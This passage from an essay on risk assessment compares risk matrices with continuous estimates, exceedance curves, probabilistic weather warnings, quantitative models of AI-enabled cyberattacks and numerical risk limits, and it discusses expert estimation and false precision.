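The simplest alternative to a cell is a point on logarithmic axes. The council plots a flood with a 3% chance of killing 200 people as a point, and draws bars through it to show how far off each estimate may be. If the errors have a standard deviation of a factor of two, the 90% range is about 1% to 9% for likelihood and about 60 to 620 for deaths. The expected loss is 6 deaths, with a 90% range of about 1.2 to 30 if the two errors are independent.

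A point still gives the flood a single death toll. A probability distribution of loss gives every possible death toll with its probability. Suppose the council compares a river flood with the failure of a dam:

| Outcome within five years | River flood | Dam failure |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 97% | 97% |
| 200 deaths | 2% | 2.9% |
| 500 deaths | 1% | 0 |
| 20,000 deaths | 0 | 0.1% |

The river and the dam each have about a 3% chance of killing between 100 and 1,000 people, so both belong in the central cell of the example matrix and score 9. If the assessor rated the dam by its worst outcome, it would score only 1 × 5 = 5. The expected losses are 9 deaths for the river and 25.8 for the dam.

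An exceedance curve presents the same information as the chance of losing more than each amount. To find a point on the curve, the council adds up the probabilities of all larger losses:

| Loss | River flood | Dam failure |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 deaths | 3% | 3% |
| More than 300 deaths | 1% | 0.1% |
| More than 1,000 deaths | 0 | 0.1% |
| More than 10,000 deaths | 0 | 0.1% |

The area under the curve is the expected loss. For the river, the curve is at 3% for the first 200 deaths and at 1% for the next 300, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 200 + 0.01 × 300 = 9 deaths. For the dam, the same calculation gives 0.03 × 200 + 0.001 × 19,800 = 25.8 deaths.

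The two curves cross. The river is ten times as likely as the dam to kill more than 300 people, but only the dam can kill more than 1,000. The worse risk therefore depends on which losses the council most wants to avoid. This choice is almost as hard to see from expected loss as from a score.

### Which errors disappear

A continuous estimate removes range compression and jumps at boundaries. The two nearly identical floods that scored 6 and 12 now differ by only 15%. It also removes rank reversals caused by the rule for rating cells, because the council compares the losses directly.

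Continuous estimates still contain errors, which can put risks in the wrong order. With factor-of-two errors on both axes, the estimates reverse the order of two risks about 31% of the time if one has twice the expected loss of the other, and 5% of the time if it has ten times as much.

Two people giving continuous estimates can also be estimating different things. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability of harm from an AI system may be low for each interaction and high for a whole year. If one conversation in a million causes harm and people have a million conversations a year, the chance of at least one harmful conversation that year is 63%. Two assessors who agree about the system could therefore give different estimates, one writing 0.0001% for each conversation and the other 63% for the year. Their estimates could also differ because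 one reports the upper end of a range, as a precaution, and the other reports the lower end.

Continuous estimates have no middle category for experts to favour, but overconfidence can cause a similar fault by making experts' ranges too narrow. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a flood would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, but such ranges contain the truth only half the time. If the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, a range that would contain the truth 90% of the time would run from about 20 to 5,200. Experts may also anchor on a figure that someone has shown them and adjust too little from it.

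Finally, deciding which risks to act on still requires a boundary. If the council acts on every risk with an expected loss above 5 deaths, it will act on only one of those two floods, because their expected losses are 4.7 and 5.4. This boundary does much less harm than one between scores, along which the expected loss can vary enormously. Every risk on the council's boundary has an expected loss of 5 deaths, so putting a nearby risk on the wrong side makes little difference.

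### Warning levels from forecast probabilities

Weather services need categories because the public has to know whether to act. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology show how a forecaster can keep a continuous estimate until the last step. Their main example is a warning for heavy rain in Sydney.

The forecaster starts with an exceedance curve for rainfall over 24 hours and reads off the chance of more than 100, 150 and 200 mm. The forecaster then puts each chance into one of four categories, with boundaries at 10%, 40% and 70%. This selects one cell in each severity column, and the service issues the highest warning level among those cells. In the example, the chance of more than 100 mm is 66%, which alone would give a yellow warning. The warning is orange because the chance of more than 200 mm is above 10%.

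The severity categories are nested, so "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme rain. Taggart and Wilke explain why with two forecasts. One gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and the other gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. With separate categories, every chance in the first forecast is below the 10% needed for a warning, so only the second leads to one. With nested categories, the first forecast has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, so it leads to a warning too.

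The probability boundaries can be based on how bad a missed event is compared with a false alarm. In an invented riverside town, residents consider a missed flood above 4 metres three times as bad as a false alarm, because the water would reach a school. The warning service should warn when the chance of such a flood exceeds 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. Above 6 metres, a miss is four times as bad because the water breaches a levee, so the boundary falls to 20%.

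Taggart and Wilke use the same reasoning to score forecasts. At a boundary t, a false alarm costs t points and a miss costs 1 − t. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is t(1 − p) for a forecast above the boundary and (1 − t)p for one below it. The first minus the second is t − p, so the forecast above the boundary has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is greater than t. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by choosing the category that matches their real estimate. Taggart and Wilke note that the product of certainty and severity lacks this property, which they see as the essence of Cox's criticism.

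They tested the scores on a million simulated days of a service that warns of extreme heat. Lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Knows only the climate, so never warns | 0.418 |
| Also knows the season's effect | 0.188 |
| Also knows the effect of large weather systems | 0.066 |
| Has the same knowledge but uses boundaries that are too low | 0.069 |
| Has the same knowledge but uses boundaries that are too high | 0.069 |

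Using the wrong boundaries made the score only about 5% worse, while not knowing about the weather systems nearly tripled it. So in this simulation, better estimates improved the score far more than better-placed boundaries did. But the wrong boundaries were off by only 5 to 10 percentage points, so a badly designed matrix could do more damage.

The results were less clear-cut when Taggart and Wilke applied the method to a real case, the heavy rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper in Queensland on 17 December 2023, using measurements from 177 rain gauges. Warnings based on a set of 51 forecasts scored best on each of the three days when warnings could have been issued. Under most ways of weighting the errors, warnings based on a single detailed forecast scored worse on the day itself than never warning at all. All the systems mostly missed the heavy rain on one stretch of coast. Taggart and Wilke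 present this single storm only as an illustration.

Keeping categories for the output lets a service change the boundaries without asking forecasters for new estimates. But a small change in an estimate can still change the warning level. In the Sydney matrix, a rise from 39% to 41% in the chance of more than 150 mm can turn a yellow warning orange. The method also never warns about anything in the lowest probability row, which would be dangerous for rare catastrophes if that row ended at 10%. If missing a catastrophe is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the boundary should be at 0.1%.

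### Numerical models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Weather forecasters can learn from daily rainfall measurements, but there is little data on harm that people have caused with AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes building estimates from smaller parts. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states.

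Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For illustration, suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected loss is 50 × 20 × 0.05 × $2 million = $100 million a year. If AI raised each factor by a quarter, the loss would be 1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4 times as large. Modest increases in all four factors can therefore matter more than a large increase in one.

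The researchers first used incident reports and crime statistics to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then linked the factors to two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For several tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimated the value a factor would have if that task were the hardest an AI system could solve.

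For each answer, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then answered again. The researchers fitted a distribution to each final answer. To combine the distributions, they repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values.

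Collecting all these numbers takes a lot of work. A single risk model, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, required about 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had a language model play five experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

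Seven of the nine risk models gave a higher expected loss with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI, with the largest relative increase for phishing. Those systems could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. OpenAI had not yet rated any model High in cybersecurity, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Murray and colleagues also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

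The estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware model, more than three quarters of the simulated values in the human experts' distribution are smaller than its mean. If the distribution were normal on a logarithmic scale, its 90% range would have to span a factor of at least 85, which is almost two severity categories in the example matrix. Uncertainty was also greater when the AI system was assumed to be more capable.

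This distribution describes how unsure experts are about the average annual damage, so it is not an exceedance curve for losses. Damage in any one year can be very different from the average. A 1% annual chance of a $100 billion attack has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the loss is zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds some amount, and that rare, extreme losses probably need a separate model.

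### How well do experts estimate numbers?

Nobody knows the true values in the ransomware model, so the researchers could not check the experts' accuracy. They could only check whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they were far from the others, while at least one hardly did. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, much like someone who always chooses the middle category of a risk matrix.

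Anchoring is a particular danger when experts review finished figures. Murray and colleagues tested for this by secretly changing three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending the figures to a reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a small error would be harder to notice than a deliberate falsification.

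The language model estimated ranges less well. In two of the eight models it was used to estimate, the expected loss was lower with AI than without it. This was partly because its output included the argument that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, and partly because its ranges were too narrow compared with the lopsided ranges in the estimates without AI. The researchers calculate the mean of a quantity from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b as (a + 4m + b)/6. Suppose a ransom without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.2 million to $10 million. The mean is $2.4 million. If the language model then puts the most likely ransom with AI at $1.2 million, with a range of $0.8 million to $2 million, the mean falls to $1.3 million. The overconfident range makes AI appear to reduce the victims' losses, even though the most likely ransom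 has gone up.

Disagreements also grow when the factors are multiplied. In the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is lower by a factor of about 11. This helps explain why the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

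Everyone in the study gave numbers, so their answers can't be compared with verbal or categorical ones. There is stronger evidence that numbers help after an expert has answered. A number avoids the misreadings that Budescu found with terms such as "very likely", and a numerical forecast is easier to check later. Murray and colleagues give the example of a prediction that AI will multiply damage by ten, which can be checked against yearly loss figures, while a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. These are good reasons to write down numbers, but doing so does not make the expert's first guess more accurate.

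### Risk tiers and numerical limits

Developers could use such estimates to place AI systems in the expected-harm tiers that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has described. Experts at a meeting of the Initiative argued for quantitative tiers because the public can't tell from a capability alone how much harm to expect, and because a number shows whether a safeguard lowers the likelihood of harm or its severity (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Tiers*).

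Numerical estimates would also let developers compare the value of safeguards with their cost. In the memo's example, a safeguard costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model. If this cut an expected harm of $100 million by 10%, it would prevent $10 million in expected harm, 20 times its cost. A developer cannot do this calculation if it knows only that the risk is "High" both with and without the safeguard. Developers could also choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that brings a system into an acceptable tier, although regulators might still require some safeguards whatever they cost.

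The tiers would bring back boundaries, so Caputo and colleagues want safety buffers that place borderline systems in the higher tier. The buffers would be larger where measurements are less accurate and where the tier is more dangerous. The experts considered cybersecurity the best candidate for numerical estimates, because companies already report incidents and small harms will probably come before large ones. For risks that nobody can quantify, they recommended tiers based on scenarios, and tiers based on capabilities only if scenarios don't work either.

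Aviation and nuclear safety both use numerical limits. The American aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 aircraft-years. Their conversion assumes that an aircraft flies every hour of the year. If 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 30 million hours a year, and a failure that just meets the limit would happen about once every 33 years.

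The British nuclear limits on the risk of death, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, apply to a year of a plant's operation. An operator must reduce a risk between these limits as far as is reasonably practicable, under a common principle that Ziosi and colleagues describe. The aviation limit also falls between them, at about 1 in 114,000 over a year of continuous flight. The comparison is loose because a crash can kill hundreds of people, but it shows how much a limit depends on its unit of exposure. A limit for AI would also need a unit, such as a year of a model's public use.

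Engineers in both industries trace how smaller failures could combine into a disaster, because they cannot show that a new design meets its limit by counting disasters. Confirming the aviation limit with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 100 years for the fleet above. Engineers often have records of the smaller failures, but estimates for the equivalent steps in an AI catastrophe rest mostly on expert judgment.

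### False precision

This lack of data is the main objection to numerical estimates of AI risk. A figure such as 2.3% looks like a measurement even if it is an expert's guess, and people may use it to compare risks or divide a budget. Ziosi and colleagues add that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to estimate clearly on any scale. A single AI risk may also consist of many interacting scenarios, with no obvious choice of which to estimate.

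The objection is strong against a number without a range but weaker against numbers in general, because a category hides the same uncertainty. An assessor who knows only that a likelihood is between 0.1% and 10% can write down that range, but choosing the category "1% to 5%" means narrowing it. Even Wisakanto and colleagues' wide bands end up as a single rating. The practical danger is that people drop the range when they pass on a number. In the ransomware model, they would probably keep the mean, even though more than three quarters of the simulated values are below it.

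Harms without a common unit are a harder problem. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, measures severity in a separate unit for each kind of harm, such as hours of outage or people affected. The council could draw one exceedance curve for deaths and another for homes lost, but it would still have to decide how many homes matter as much as a life. Categories can help because they require such comparisons only at the boundaries. Taggart and Wilke describe a warning level for hailstones of at least 20 mm or gusts of at least 25 metres per second. Someone has to judge that hail and wind at those thresholds are about equally serious, but doesn't have to match every size of hailstone to a wind speed.

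Extreme harms can also make expected loss useless. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the severity would appear to be infinite if there were even a negligible chance that a model causes an existential catastrophe. Expected loss would then be infinite at any probability above zero, so a one-in-a-billion risk would count the same as a one-in-ten risk. An exceedance curve avoids this because it shows the chance of a loss that large as an ordinary probability, which a regulator can set a limit for.

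Recent work has made the definitions more precise but still relies on judgment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, includes the cyber models among the few publications that form the field's foundation. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period, but its model includes no direct observations of the losses or their probabilities. *R-BED* multiplies the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm and the expected severity, and requires separate evidence for each. Its developers do not claim that it has been validated for forecasting losses.

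A rough estimate can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a regulator allows a model to cause at most $100 million in expected damage a year, and experts estimate the expected damage at between $1 billion and $85 billion. The range spans a factor of 85, but all of it is above the limit, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision. A range of $20 million to $1.7 billion also spans a factor of 85, but it includes the limit. The regulator would then know that the evidence did not show whether the model met the limit, and could ask for better tests or require a safety margin.
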